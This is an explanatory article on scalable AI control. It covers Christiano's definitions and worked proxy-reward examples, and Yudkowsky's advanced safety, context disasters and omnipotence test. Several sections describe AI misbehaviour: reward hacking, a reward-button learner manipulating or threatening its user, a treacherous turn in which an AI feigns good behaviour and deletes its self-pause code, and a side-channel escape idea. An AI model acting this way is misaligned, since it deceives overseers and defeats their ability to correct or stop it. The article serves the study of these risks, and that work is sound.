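# Scalability as a requirement on AI control: whether oversight keeps working as systems grow more capable

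## What it means to control an AI system, and how control can stop working

AI control, in the broad sense used by the researcher Paul Christiano, is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its users want, to the best of its abilities. Christiano, who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, described the problem in *Scalable AI control*, a short December 2015 post on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. A control scheme is any method that aims to solve this problem, such as asking clients to rate a system's work or having a second AI system check it. Some schemes work well on a weak system but fail on a stronger one, and the people who rely on them may not notice.

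The phrase has since gained a narrower meaning. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, defines control as the mechanisms that restrain a system if it acts against human interests, such as monitoring, barriers around the system or a kill switch. CeSIA contrasts this with alignment, the attempt to build a system whose preferences do not diverge from people's. In the narrower sense, good control means safeguards that hold even if the model is misaligned and works toward something its users do not want. Christiano's older sense covers both control in this sense and alignment, and "AI control" has that broader meaning from here on.

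### Reward, ratings and proxies

Developers build a modern AI system by adjusting the numbers in a large network until its outputs improve, rather than by writing out step by step how it should answer a question. One way of doing this is reinforcement learning, in which the system produces an output, the output receives a numerical grade called the reward, and the training procedure makes highly graded outputs more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Essays and advice have no score, so developers use human ratings. Typically, raters see two answers and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and use its predictions to grade the first system during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, outlines this procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also describes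 a common precaution, a penalty that grows as the system's behaviour moves away from what it was before this stage of training.

The reward model predicts what raters choose, and raters choose what looks better to them. No part of the procedure measures what they would want if they knew everything relevant. The reward is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, as is a program that checks whether code passes its tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses r\*(x, y) for the true value of an output y in answer to a prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy reward. The proxy is misspecified whenever r̃ ranks outputs differently from r\*. By that standard, almost every rating or score is misspecified. In practice, misspecification matters when training pushes the system toward outputs on which the two rankings disagree.

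### How a proxy comes apart

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a system can give three answers to a prompt. Before training, it gives answer A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward puts a weight of 0.6 on acceptability and 0.4 on an irrelevant feature, such as polish, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards are therefore 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C. Anyone who checked this reward against the system's ordinary output would find it satisfactory, because A is more acceptable than B and gets a higher reward, and C rarely appears. But if training optimizes the reward strongly enough, the system gives C every time, because C has the highest reward despite being the least acceptable answer.

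It helps to see what happens on the way there. With the drift penalty in place, the best the system can do is to multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(λr) and rescale, where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the push toward reward relative to the penalty. The example's numbers then give these averages:

| Pressure λ | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 0.552 | 0.74 |
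| 30 | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| no limit | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Moderate pressure helps considerably, because it mostly moves the system from B to A. Beyond a λ of about 30, the reward rises by only another 0.02, while acceptability falls by more than half. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement throughout.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton likewise found that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually make results worse, in an experiment described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They measured real quality with a stronger reward model, so strictly the finding is about how one model departs from another. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Rafailov and colleagues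 later found the same rise and fall in quality in training methods that use no separate reward model.

Sometimes the true value never rises at all. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy for a legal reasoning model rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 gradings, the smoothed proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The surface features changed as the proxy's designers intended until the answers reached their length limit. This failure is milder than the one in the table because the increase in proxy reward did no measured harm.

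Which of these outcomes is likely depends more on the proxy's worst errors than on its typical ones. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the theory in terms of tails, or how often extreme values occur. If extremes of real quality are more common than extremes of error, the highest-scoring outputs are mostly good, and further optimization stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the benefit of further optimization shrinks to nothing, and then it does harm.

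Greater capability adds to the pressure that comes from training, because a more capable system can reach outputs that a weaker one would never find. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a game-playing system whose reward is the score. If the system could find glitches that yield very high scores, it would exploit them and ignore the parts of the game its programmers cared about. Greater ability could therefore make it less likely to win in the way they intended.

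*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example with higher stakes, in which a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. A weak agent could hardly get a change accepted, so it would be unlikely to do serious damage. A very capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and could pass the tests by altering the simulator. It would then earn a high reward while putting the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

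Marklund and colleagues also prove two general results about proxies that score only outcomes. The first, which they call Goldilocks' law, is that even a proxy carrying little information about what the designer wants can lead to better results than leaving things as they are, if capability is held to the right level. The second is that when capability is high enough to maximize the proxy fully, the results are catastrophic unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of that information. The second proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, since people who dislike one blackout will dislike the next, and Marklund and colleagues relax it only by sorting outcomes into groups with the same value. The theorem shows how high capability could make a helpful proxy dangerous, but not how likely this is with the proxies developers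 use.

### The party planner

Christiano gives the example of an AI system that plans parties. A client reads each plan and rates it, and training makes highly rated plans more likely. Suppose first that the system knows no more about parties than the client does. It proposes an outdoor dinner with no cover in case of rain, and the client, who has sat through such a dinner, rates the plan poorly. Because the client can recognize bad plans, high ratings go to good ones, and training on the ratings makes the parties better.

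Now suppose the planner is world-class but the client is no better at judging plans than before. The client gives middling ratings to some of the best plans because they depend on judgments the client can't follow, perhaps about which guests will get on. Other plans read beautifully but would make for a dull evening. The client can't tell which plans would work, so they give the top rating to whichever reads best. The planner will then have to produce a plan that looks good to the client rather than one that would be good, as Christiano puts it on Arbital.

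The rating scheme is the same in both cases. What has grown is the capability gap, the distance by which a system exceeds its supervisor in ability. (The supervisor is whoever judges the system's behaviour, in this case the client.)

An obvious repair is to rate the party afterwards instead of the plan. Christiano expects repairs like this to keep working for quite some time. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021), he compared a poorly aligned AI system to an employee who cares only about good performance reviews but can still do a lot of useful work. If the employee fakes a week's figures, the employer can start judging each week by how it looks a month later, so that faking no longer leads to a good review. The employer can fix every failure he has observed in this way. But the employee still cares only about the reviews, and the remaining failures are those that take longer, or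 are more elaborate, than anything the reviews have covered. Christiano fears an irreversible failure, in which AI systems deceive people permanently or people discover the deception only after losing control of the reviews.

Filan asked why anyone would rely on a fix that so predictably leaves the worst case possible. Christiano answered that it would be hard to know whether the worst case was still possible. An employer whose staff have never caused a disaster, and who expects to learn of any misconduct within five years, can reasonably argue for carrying on.

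Some philosophers think that people who worry about proxies underestimate how much current systems understand. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asked GPT-4o whether, given the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. One conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power, but it is some evidence against the idea that a machine would follow a badly worded order literally. The party planner's failure, however, does not come from misreading an order. A system could understand perfectly well what makes a party good, and training on the client's ratings would still favour the plan that reads best.

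### The control problem as a gap

The planner example also fits Christiano's more precise definition of his goal, which is to minimize the gap between how well AI systems can serve our values and how well they can serve other values. If the world-class planner's income depended on parties, it would use all its skill to throw the most profitable one. When it works for the client's ratings, it uses part of that skill to make the plan look good. The client therefore gets worse parties than the system is able to provide.

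Christiano traced the possible gap to the kinds of goal developers know how to give a system. They may be especially good at building systems that pursue a goal defined by the system's own experiences, such as a reward, or a goal with a simple explicit description. If human values are neither kind of goal, the most capable systems available will pursue simple proxies for those values.

Taken literally, the definition requires comparing things that have no common unit, such as a good party and a warehouse full of paperclips. Human values might also be harder to realize than other values, however good the control scheme. Christiano's answer relies on instrumental subgoals, which are useful for almost any end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of them, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) reproduces, includes self-preservation, better technology and acquiring resources. These subgoals are much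 the same whatever the final goal, so they provide a common basis for comparison.

Suppose two equally able systems manage identical funds, one on behalf of a family and the other in pursuit of a simple numerical target. If the second regularly ends the year with more money and better protection against theft, there is a gap between them, and its size can be measured from the accounts. Christiano thought that closing the gap for these shared subgoals alone would be pretty good news for safety. In his view, most catastrophic scenarios happen because AI systems fail to secure such things on people's behalf.

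People disagree about whether AI systems will seek resources and power. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that certain things would help with most goals from the claim that intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank. His objection is to inferring the second claim from the first, and Christiano's yardstick depends only on the first.

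Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, raises a doubt that bears more directly on the measurement. He finds at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but concludes that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. Two sums of money are easy to compare, but it is much less clear how to compare a sum of money with political influence, or a patent with a year of computing time. Christiano's gap is therefore probably measurable in simple cases and a matter of judgment in others.

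In 2015, Christiano saw no such gap in existing systems. That was weak evidence about the methods then in use, because a method can succeed simply because no existing system is able to defeat it. Taylor and colleagues regard a solution as unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover, or not being able to think of a particular strategy. The client's ratings depend on this kind of inability. They work as long as the planner cannot make a plan look better than it is, a condition the client never had reason to write down. Christiano calls a control scheme scalable, roughly, if it keeps working as systems improve, and he asks whether each scheme rests on "implicit assumptions about the limitations of our systems".

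## Christiano's definition of a scalable control scheme

Christiano published *Scalable AI control* on 5 December 2015, according to the bibliography of Taylor and colleagues. He asks that a control scheme keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. He adds that we shouldn't be satisfied with schemes that will eventually break down or that need continuous innovation to keep up with AI. This excludes even a scheme that researchers always manage to repair in time.

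The definition was meant to help researchers study control using existing systems. Christiano saw no control gap in the systems of 2015, so researchers who worried about control had few failures to study. He proposed that they build control schemes for those systems anyway and ask whether the schemes would still work on better ones. Answering that question takes some theory because the better systems don't exist yet, as Christiano acknowledges in Arbital's *A possible stance for AI control research*. He thought the theory would be much easier with a working implementation to argue about.

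### Scalable to what?

AI systems can improve in different ways, so Christiano thinks a scheme can only be called scalable with respect to a particular kind of progress. His easy examples are faster computers, better optimization (finding high-scoring outputs more reliably) and richer model classes (networks that can represent more kinds of behaviour).

Changing the weights in the earlier three-answer example shows why the kind of progress matters. In the original version, C, the polished but least acceptable answer, narrowly beat A, the best one. Suppose the developer raises the weight on acceptability from 0.6 to 0.62 and lowers the weight on polish from 0.4 to 0.38. A now beats C by 0.634 to 0.628, so even a perfect optimizer will give the best answer, and the revised reward is scalable with respect to better optimization.

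The scheme isn't scalable with respect to richer models. A richer model could write a fourth answer, D, with a polish of 1.0 and an acceptability of 0.45, half that of A. D would score 0.659, and a strong optimizer would switch to it. The developer could adjust the weights again, but the scheme would depend on someone noticing each new answer of this kind.

Christiano would ideally like schemes that can handle any possible progress in AI. He suggests working up to this by considering currently impractical techniques, then specific capabilities future systems might have, and eventually developments nobody has anticipated. The scheme must rest on fewer assumptions at each step. In 2015, he thought concrete, foreseeable developments were already hard enough to handle.

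### A perfect optimizer

For systems that learn from explicit feedback, the test of scalability is especially simple. We can imagine the system getting better and better at earning reward and ask whether the control scheme still works. In the limit, the system chooses the output with the highest reward. If the scheme gives good results even then, it doesn't rely on the system being a weak optimizer.

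In this limit only the order of the rewards matters, so a difference of 0.006 between A and C was enough. Real systems never reach this limit, so a scheme could fail the test and still work for every system anyone builds. The developer would then need some other reason to believe optimization will stay weak enough.

Christiano credits this way of thinking to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind the research agenda by Taylor and colleagues. MIRI's version differs slightly because it considers a system that might optimize any precisely defined objective, not only one that people supply through feedback.

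In his own version, he assumes that reinforcement learning, broadly construed, will remain a dominant method in AI, which he called plausible though unlikely. He also assumes that nobody will make progress in reward engineering, the design of rewards that capture what people want. He called this second assumption implausible but made it anyway because he wanted to understand reward engineering, and assuming that other people will solve a problem is a poor way to find out what a solution requires.

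### How much extra work is acceptable?

Christiano allows for some modification of a control scheme by future developers, because very few algorithms would work unchanged in a radically different setting. He would be happy with a scheme that made future systems 1% harder to deploy. He would also accept a constant amount of work each time someone applies an existing technique to a new problem.

Christiano objects to a scheme if scaling it relies on insights that nobody has had yet, on an unknown and potentially large amount of work, or on an amount of work that is large compared with all AI research. An unknown amount of work counts against a scheme even if it later turns out to be small. Someone who says "we'll fix the ratings when they stop working" might be right, but they haven't described a scalable scheme, because they can't say what the fix is or how much work it will take.

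Human supervision is an example of overhead that can become unmanageable. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) describes a project in which Christiano argued that meaningful human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI becomes more capable. Evaluating a decision well can take several hours, even if the machine made it in one second. Suppose a machine makes one decision per second for eight hours, and each takes three hours to review. Reviewing all of that day's decisions would take 86,400 hours, or about 43 years of full-time work.

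Christiano's remedy is to review only the decisions where feedback would most reduce uncertainty. For example, the first time a phone interrupts a call with a calendar alert, an evaluator could investigate, ask the owner about it and teach the phone a general lesson. The number of reviews then needn't grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

This reduces the work of supervision but doesn't make the supervisor any better at it. An amateur chess player who spends hours on a stronger player's move can consider the alternatives and come to understand it. But a person who hasn't mastered chess might criticize a computer's move and only later realize that it was correct. If the reviewer can't judge the moves in the sample, choosing the sample well won't help. Kumar reports that Christiano proposed having AI systems do much of the evaluating in that case.

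### The reward button

Christiano gives two examples of schemes that aren't scalable, which fail in quite different ways. In one, a user holds a button that controls a reinforcement learner's reward. The user asks for something and presses the button when the learner succeeds. Over time, the learner should become good at interpreting and carrying out requests. Christiano thought this would be a fine approach for the systems of 2015, except that none of them was clever enough to make it worthwhile.

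As the learner becomes more capable, the user may be unable to tell good work from bad, as with the party planner. The learner might also find ways to get the button pressed besides doing good work. On Arbital, Christiano writes that the learner really cares only about the reward signal, so it is liable to manipulate, deceive or threaten the user.

Suppose that honest work earns a reward 90% of the time. A weak learner that tried to trick the user would succeed perhaps 1% of the time, so it does better by working. If a stronger learner could trick or frighten the user 95% of the time, it would do better by manipulating the user, even though the button and the user are the same as before. The scheme worked only because the learner was bad at manipulation, and months of good behaviour would not have revealed this.

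The argument assumes that the learner is trying to get reward. A perfect optimizer does this by definition, but a trained system might have learned something else, such as a general habit of doing what users ask. It could then choose not to threaten the user even if threats would get it more reward. Christiano's example therefore shows that the button gives a capable system no reason not to turn against its user, though not that every such system would. That is enough to make the scheme unscalable if we can't predict what the system will learn.

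Meanwhile, a learner has to keep running to keep receiving reward, and a more powerful one would become much better at protecting itself, so the control gap widens.

### Imitated driving

The other example is a car that learns by copying an expert driver. A computer records the sensor readings and what the expert does. Developers then train a model to predict the expert's action from the readings, and the car does whatever the model predicts. Christiano supposes that this produces acceptable driving, though he notes that in reality it has serious problems.

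The car will never drive much better than a person, however good the learning becomes. Even a driver who expects the car ahead to brake takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond to its brake lights. The model learns this delay too, although the computer doesn't need it. At 100 km/h, a car with a 300-millisecond delay travels more than 8 metres before it starts to brake. A better learner would keep the delay and probably copy it more accurately.

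Christiano says that developers with sophisticated learning systems could probably outperform cars that learn by imitation if they specified the goal of driving (don't crash, give a smooth ride, arrive quickly) and let the system work out how to achieve it. But the specified goal is a proxy for what the designers want, and a capable system might satisfy it in ways they would hate. Developers who want the better performance therefore have to give up some of the safety of imitation.

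Imitated driving counts as unscalable only because Christiano measures scalability by the control gap, which grows as other systems improve and the imitator's performance stays the same. This is odd by the plain wording of the definition, since the scheme doesn't break down and the car drives as well in ten years as it does today.

In the 2015 post, "scalable" covers both safety and competitiveness. The button fails because a capable learner may act against its user, while imitation fails because it prevents a capable learner from using its capability. Taylor and colleagues read the post in much the same way, citing it for the claim that if alignment techniques can't scale with intelligence, large gaps will emerge between what people can achieve safely with AI and what they can achieve efficiently.

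An unsafe scheme can hurt the people who use it, while an uncompetitive one is safe for its users and causes trouble mainly if other people decide not to use it.

### Why plan for a future he didn't expect?

In 2015, Christiano guessed that doing nothing about control would scale to the AI progress that actually occurs. He expected that by the time people were good at building AI systems at all, they would be good at building ones that do what they want. If so, control requires no further insight.

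He worked on less favourable futures partly as a hedge, since the problem might turn out to be serious, and partly as a way to find useful research problems. He compares himself to a safety engineer at a car company that is designing its 2018 model. It would be silly for the engineer to assume that the car will include all reasonable precautions and conclude that there is nothing to do, because coming up with those precautions is the engineer's job. Imagining the car without them is a way to see what it needs.

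The analogy also suggests that Christiano's optimism depended on other people doing this kind of work. The 2018 car will be safe because engineers didn't take its safety for granted. Saying that a control scheme isn't scalable means that it will fail if AI progresses in a certain way and nobody improves the scheme. Showing that failure is likely would take a separate argument about how AI will progress and how much people will improve their methods as it does.

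### The alternatives he considered

Christiano thought research on control could also sensibly be organized around something other than scalability. One alternative was to start from a long-term vision of how advanced AI might serve human interests and identify the obstacles to it. He saw MIRI's agenda as an example. His main worry was that most of the agenda's critics rejected the vision itself, and researchers had no agreed way to settle that dispute. Even spectacular progress on MIRI's problems wouldn't have satisfied those critics.

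Another was what he called the steering problem. If we could use human-level cognitive abilities like functions in a programming library, could we write a program as useful as a well-motivated person with the same abilities? Christiano found the question helpful but imprecise, and real AI systems may not come with abilities packaged this way.

Researchers could also study model problems, which are small settings where control is already difficult. They might choose a task at which AI beats people and people can't easily judge the results. The difficulty exists today, so this requires no argument about scaling, though the stakes are usually small. Or they might invent a game in which a weak learner has to direct a much more powerful assistant. A solution to the game might not work outside it. For example, the learner could pass its reward signal to the assistant, but people have no such signal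 to pass on.

In Arbital's post on research priorities, Christiano also answers an objection to working with current methods. The objection is that someone who had followed his advice in the past would have studied how to control expert systems, an older type of AI, and that this work would be of little use today. He replies that the research still sounds pretty good to him. If there had been even a 10% chance of similar techniques scaling far past human level, it would have been well worth doing, and later researchers could easily have made up a ten-year delay on more abstract questions. He says he isn't sure where he and his critics really disagree.

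### The aligned analog

Christiano's slides from January 2017 give a more structured version of the goal. They start with a benchmark AI, meaning any AI system that developers could build from a set of ingredients without worrying about control. The task is to use the same ingredients to build an "aligned analog", which should be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark. Both properties should continue to hold as the ingredients improve.

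This version is much clearer because we compare two systems made from the same parts instead of asking whether a scheme works well in general. According to the slides, it also means that each possible AI poses a different problem. A solution for one learning algorithm might therefore be useless for another.

Combining techniques could also pose new problems, even if researchers can align systems that use each technique separately. Christiano hoped to handle techniques one at a time, then the combinations that developers seemed most likely to use. He expected many combinations to be manageable, but he thought the programme was unlikely to succeed without new abstractions.

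His worked example is an aligned analog of model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions earn reward without explicitly modeling its surroundings. The key challenge is producing the reward. An expert first trains a weak agent using demonstrations or feedback. The expert and the agent then work together, taking longer to think, to find better decisions than the agent could find alone. These decisions help train a stronger agent, and the process repeats.

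The slides include a few lines of code in which the program imports its reinforcement learning algorithm from a separate library. If someone invents a better algorithm, the developer can swap it in without changing the rest of the program. This illustrates what it would mean for the scheme to keep working when its ingredients improve.

For this to work, the expert must outperform the agent alone when given the agent's help and extra time, and the combined system must remain aligned. Christiano listed this condition among the problems still to solve. Preserving alignment is demanding because the process has many rounds. If each round independently had a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through fifty rounds would be only about 61%. Real errors might be correlated, or later rounds might correct them, so the figure is only an illustration.

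### Secure, competitive and scalable

In February 2017 Christiano set out three requirements for alignment research, including scalability. The list separated ideas that the 2015 post had combined.

A secure scheme works even under the conditions an adversary would choose to make it fail. Christiano doesn't expect AI systems to perform well on every input, but he hopes they will never respond to a bad one by actively trying to hurt us, at least while we keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. Testing alone can't establish that a scheme is secure, because the tests may not include the worst input.

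A competitive scheme produces systems about as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build. It shouldn't need much more data or computing power, or extra engineering for each new field, and it shouldn't restrict developers to particular techniques. Christiano remarks that it's easy to avoid building an unsafe AI system, because you can build a spreadsheet instead, so the important question is how much you have to give up for safety.

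Christiano calls a control scheme scalable if it continues to work just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. He mentions Yudkowsky's omnipotence test as a more colourful version of the same idea. He expects the requirement to rule out a lot, probably including any hand-written reward function.

A scheme can meet some of the three requirements without meeting the others. Imitated driving may well be scalable in this narrower sense, but it isn't competitive. The reward button adds little overhead and places few limits on the learner, but it isn't scalable. A scheme could also add little overhead and work on ordinary inputs at every level of capability, but it wouldn't be secure if it failed badly on a few rare inputs.

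### A cost that falls towards zero

Christiano also gave a more exact criterion for competitiveness. He would count a scheme as a success if the extra resources it needs grow sublinearly, so that the fraction of resources going to alignment research and run-time overhead falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful.

The following figures are an illustration and don't come from any real project. Each cell gives the cost of alignment and, in brackets, that cost as a percentage of capability spending:

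| Capability spending | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sublinear cost | 10 (10%) | 32 (3.2%) | 100 (1%) |
| Constant share | 1 (1%) | 10 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Faster than linear | 10 (10%) | 158 (16%) | 2,512 (25%) |

In the sublinear row, alignment costs grow with the square root of capability spending, so multiplying spending by ten multiplies costs by only about 3.2. In the last row, costs grow with spending to the power of 1.2, so the same increase in spending multiplies costs by almost 16. In general, if costs grow as spending to the power k, the share changes as spending to the power k − 1, so it falls towards zero only if k is less than 1.

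The constant-share scheme fails this criterion, even though Christiano said in 2015 that a 1% increase in difficulty would be great. It is also the cheapest scheme in the table until spending reaches 10,000, where it costs the same as the sublinear one. A developer is unlikely to abandon a reliable scheme over a constant 1%, so the later criterion seems stricter than competitiveness requires in practice.

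A scheme can also fail the criterion because of run-time overhead, which is more serious. If a second system of equal size checks every output, it roughly doubles the computing required at every level of capability. To pass, the checker would have to use a shrinking share of the computing as capability grows, perhaps by examining a smaller fraction of the outputs.

A falling share isn't enough on its own, either. Suppose a scheme has a fixed cost of 5 and also takes 5% of capability spending. At the three levels in the table, it would cost 10, 55 and 505, or 10%, 5.5% and 5.05% of that spending. The share would never fall below 5%, though a developer who had seen only the first two figures might think it was approaching zero.

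## Stricter versions of the idea: advanced safety, the omnipotence test and robustness to scale

Around the time Christiano was working out his definition, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was writing on Arbital about a closely related property. He left competitiveness aside and asked whether an AI would stay harmless through much larger and more sudden gains in capability than Christiano considered.

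### Advanced safety

A proposal for building an AI is advanced-safe if it succeeds, or fails safely, when the AI becomes much smarter than its developers. Arbital's *Advanced safety* has a list of situations that such a proposal must survive. The AI might:

- know more than its developers, or judge probabilities better
- learn facts that they don't know
- search through more strategies than they can consider
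- meet practical problems that they didn't foresee in detail
- gain power quickly
- have more cognitive power than it had when they tested it
- use strategies that wouldn't make sense to them even with an explanation in advance

Different oversight schemes fail under different kinds of advances in capability. A client who rates party plans may misjudge them once the planner knows more about parties than the client does, even if the planner never improves again. A guard who is supposed to switch off a misbehaving machine may act too late if the machine gains power within seconds, even if it knows nothing that he doesn't.

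Yudkowsky wanted a separate term because some difficulties may be absent or milder in weaker systems. An AI that can't model its programmers can't set out to deceive them, so researchers might work with such systems for years without learning how to prevent deception.

He allows that a scheme without this property might be good enough for an AI that is powerful enough to be useful and that people know will not become advanced. Even then, the AI might be brilliant at one thing. For example, if a logistics system of modest general ability were superb at finding loopholes in contracts, its operators would be dealing with an advanced agent whenever it handled a contract.

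### Context disasters

Arbital's *Context disaster* describes the failure that advanced safety is meant to prevent, in which a design behaves well while the AI is weak and badly once it is smarter. In the main example, programmers train an AI to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by performing its tasks well. When it discovers that it can also make people smile by tickling them with the robots it controls, the programmers change its goal to rule this out. Later it learns that heroin would produce far more of what its goal counts as happiness. By then it can predict that the programmers would change its goal again, so it behaves well until nobody can stop it.

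The AI makes decisions in the same way throughout the story. The tickling happens because it has gained a new option, a type of failure that Yudkowsky calls "more options, more problems". The good behaviour before the heroin is deception, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. We can tell the two apart by looking at what the programmers and the AI each expect. Let V be the value to people of the plan that best serves the AI's goal at the time, where 0 is the value of never running the AI:

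| | Programmers' early estimate of V | AI's early estimate of V | AI's later estimate of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| More options | above 0 | above 0 | below 0 |
| Treacherous turn | above 0 | below 0 | below 0 |

The two cases differ only in the AI's early estimate. If the programmers could read that estimate, they would catch a treacherous turn before it happened. In the other case they would find nothing wrong, because the AI doesn't yet know about the harmful options it will later choose. Yudkowsky also gives a more exact version of the treacherous turn, in which the AI expects good results for people in the short run and bad ones in the long run, so the programmers are right about everything they have seen so far.

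A remaining category, "revving into the red", covers cases where more computing power pushes some part of the AI into strange behaviour. Suppose an AI weighs each action by multiplying the size of its effects by their probability. While it considers only ordinary possibilities, a 90% chance of helping ten people counts as nine people helped. Once it can imagine vastly larger universes, a one-in-a-trillion chance of helping 10^20 people counts as 100 million people helped. Far-fetched possibilities then dominate its decisions, though it hasn't deceived anyone or got any ordinary fact wrong.

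An obvious response to predictions of AI catastrophe is to test the AI thoroughly before releasing it, which the philosopher John Danaher called the "safety test objection." Some of Yudkowsky's replies concern the testing itself. The leading project might be careless, or its standards might be so high that no AI passes and someone lowers them. The AI might also influence the outside world through the people observing it.

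His main reply is that good behaviour in a weak AI may not carry over to a strong one. If we draw balls at random from a barrel, we can say a lot about the next ball from that barrel, but not about one from a different barrel. He doesn't think this is enough by itself to dismiss testing, since the same argument would stop us from measuring an electron's mass one year and relying on it the next. We need a particular reason to expect a difference, and context disasters are meant to provide one.

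On deception, Yudkowsky compares the AI to a possible con man. Suppose someone is due to give you a billion dollars tomorrow, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. You can't test his honesty by asking him for five-dollar bills today, because an honest donor and a con man would both hand them over.

How much this matters depends on how good the AI is at pretending. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI is only pretending to be well-behaved, and that a well-behaved AI would pass every test. If a pretender would fail 10% of tests, passing twenty tests lowers that chance to about 3%. If it would fail only one test in a thousand, passing twenty lowers the chance only to 19.7%, so behavioural testing gives almost no evidence about a skilled deceiver.

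This troubled Danaher because it seems to mean that no amount of empirical evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky agrees that evidence about the short-term results of the AI's outward behaviour could not rule one out. He thinks other evidence could still help, such as a permanent record of the AI's thoughts that would capture its first intention to hide them. The recording would have to start before the AI learned how to fool it.

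### The omnipotence test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (last revised in April 2016), Yudkowsky takes advanced safety to its extreme. He asks what would happen if an AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If we predict that it would act destructively, he thinks we should treat this as a bug, however unlikely the scenario.

Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's code and make its engines explode. Even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, the engineers would call this a major bug, since correct code shouldn't blow up the rocket in any circumstances. Yudkowsky thinks code that fails like this is handling some more general case wrongly. For example, the code might divide by the difference between two angles. It would then crash whenever the two readings were equal, and a faulty sensor could cause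 that tomorrow.

In the same way, an AI that would hurt people if it were omnipotent already has something wrong with it, and only its lack of knowledge and power keeps people safe. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would write that program when they could write a different one.

The analogy isn't perfect, because planets do eventually line up but no AI will ever be omnipotent. Engineers estimate the heaviest load a bridge will carry and add a margin. They don't call the bridge faulty because it would collapse under an infinite load. Perhaps AI developers could treat capability the same way.

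Yudkowsky answers that we can't be very confident about the upper limits of an advanced agent's power. An AI with a harmful goal may also look for exactly the option that its designers assumed it lacked, whereas a lorry doesn't look for the weakest point of a bridge. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that search for plans, and much weaker for a program that only labels photographs. Yudkowsky limits the test to agents meant to act in the full complexity of the real world.

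One reader of Arbital's article on advanced safety asked whether imagining omniscience and omnipotence adds anything to the less extreme concept. One benefit is that designers no longer have to guess how much knowledge or power would make a scheme unsafe. If a scheme is safe only as long as the AI doesn't learn a certain password, a designer who imagines that the AI knows everything will see that weakness at once, without a long argument about whether the AI could learn the password.

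### An AI that pauses itself

Yudkowsky compares two ways to guard against a sudden gain in an AI's power. Programmers could watch the AI and press a pause button if it becomes unexpectedly powerful, but the button is useless if the AI's abilities jump faster than they can react, for example in two minutes when they need ten. Or they could design the AI to detect any new capability that nobody has approved, and to pause until someone has vetted it. He prefers the self-pausing design even if the AI has never improved much in a day and a two-minute jump seems absurd, because safety then doesn't depend on such a jump being impossible.

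Yudkowsky accepts that an AI design may be unable to use unlimited power well, or even safely. The AI can still pass the omnipotence test by noticing that something strange has happened and suspending itself to disk, which makes the test much less demanding than it sounds. An AI that shut down at every surprise would pass, though it might be nearly useless, and Christiano would reject it as uncompetitive.

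Yudkowsky also recommends listing the plans an AI may carry out instead of the plans it may not. Suppose a household robot has a list of 200 forbidden actions, and an upgrade gives it 1,000 new options, of which 30 are harmful. The list will block only the harmful options its designers foresaw. A robot with a list of 200 permitted actions would try nothing new without its owners' approval, so they would also have to wait to use the 970 harmless options.

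One of Yudkowsky's own examples of a context disaster shows a weakness in self-pausing. Programmers install code that detects a certain kind of bad thought, suspends the AI and lets them correct its goals. The code works throughout development. Then a more advanced version of the AI examines the code, realizes that running it could only get in the way of its current goals, and deletes it. A self-pausing AI therefore passes the omnipotence test only if it would still choose to pause when it had the power not to.

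### The non-adversarial principle

This is an instance of a more general rule. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that, by design, an AI and its operators should never come into conflict. If the AI has an off-switch, designers should first work out how to make it want the switch to exist, and only then how to protect the switch from it. If an AI is searching for a way around a safety measure, the design has already failed, even if the search finds nothing. Designers can't be confident they have blocked every route that a superhuman search might find. For example, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI without an Internet connection might produce mobile phone signals by timing its use of memory.

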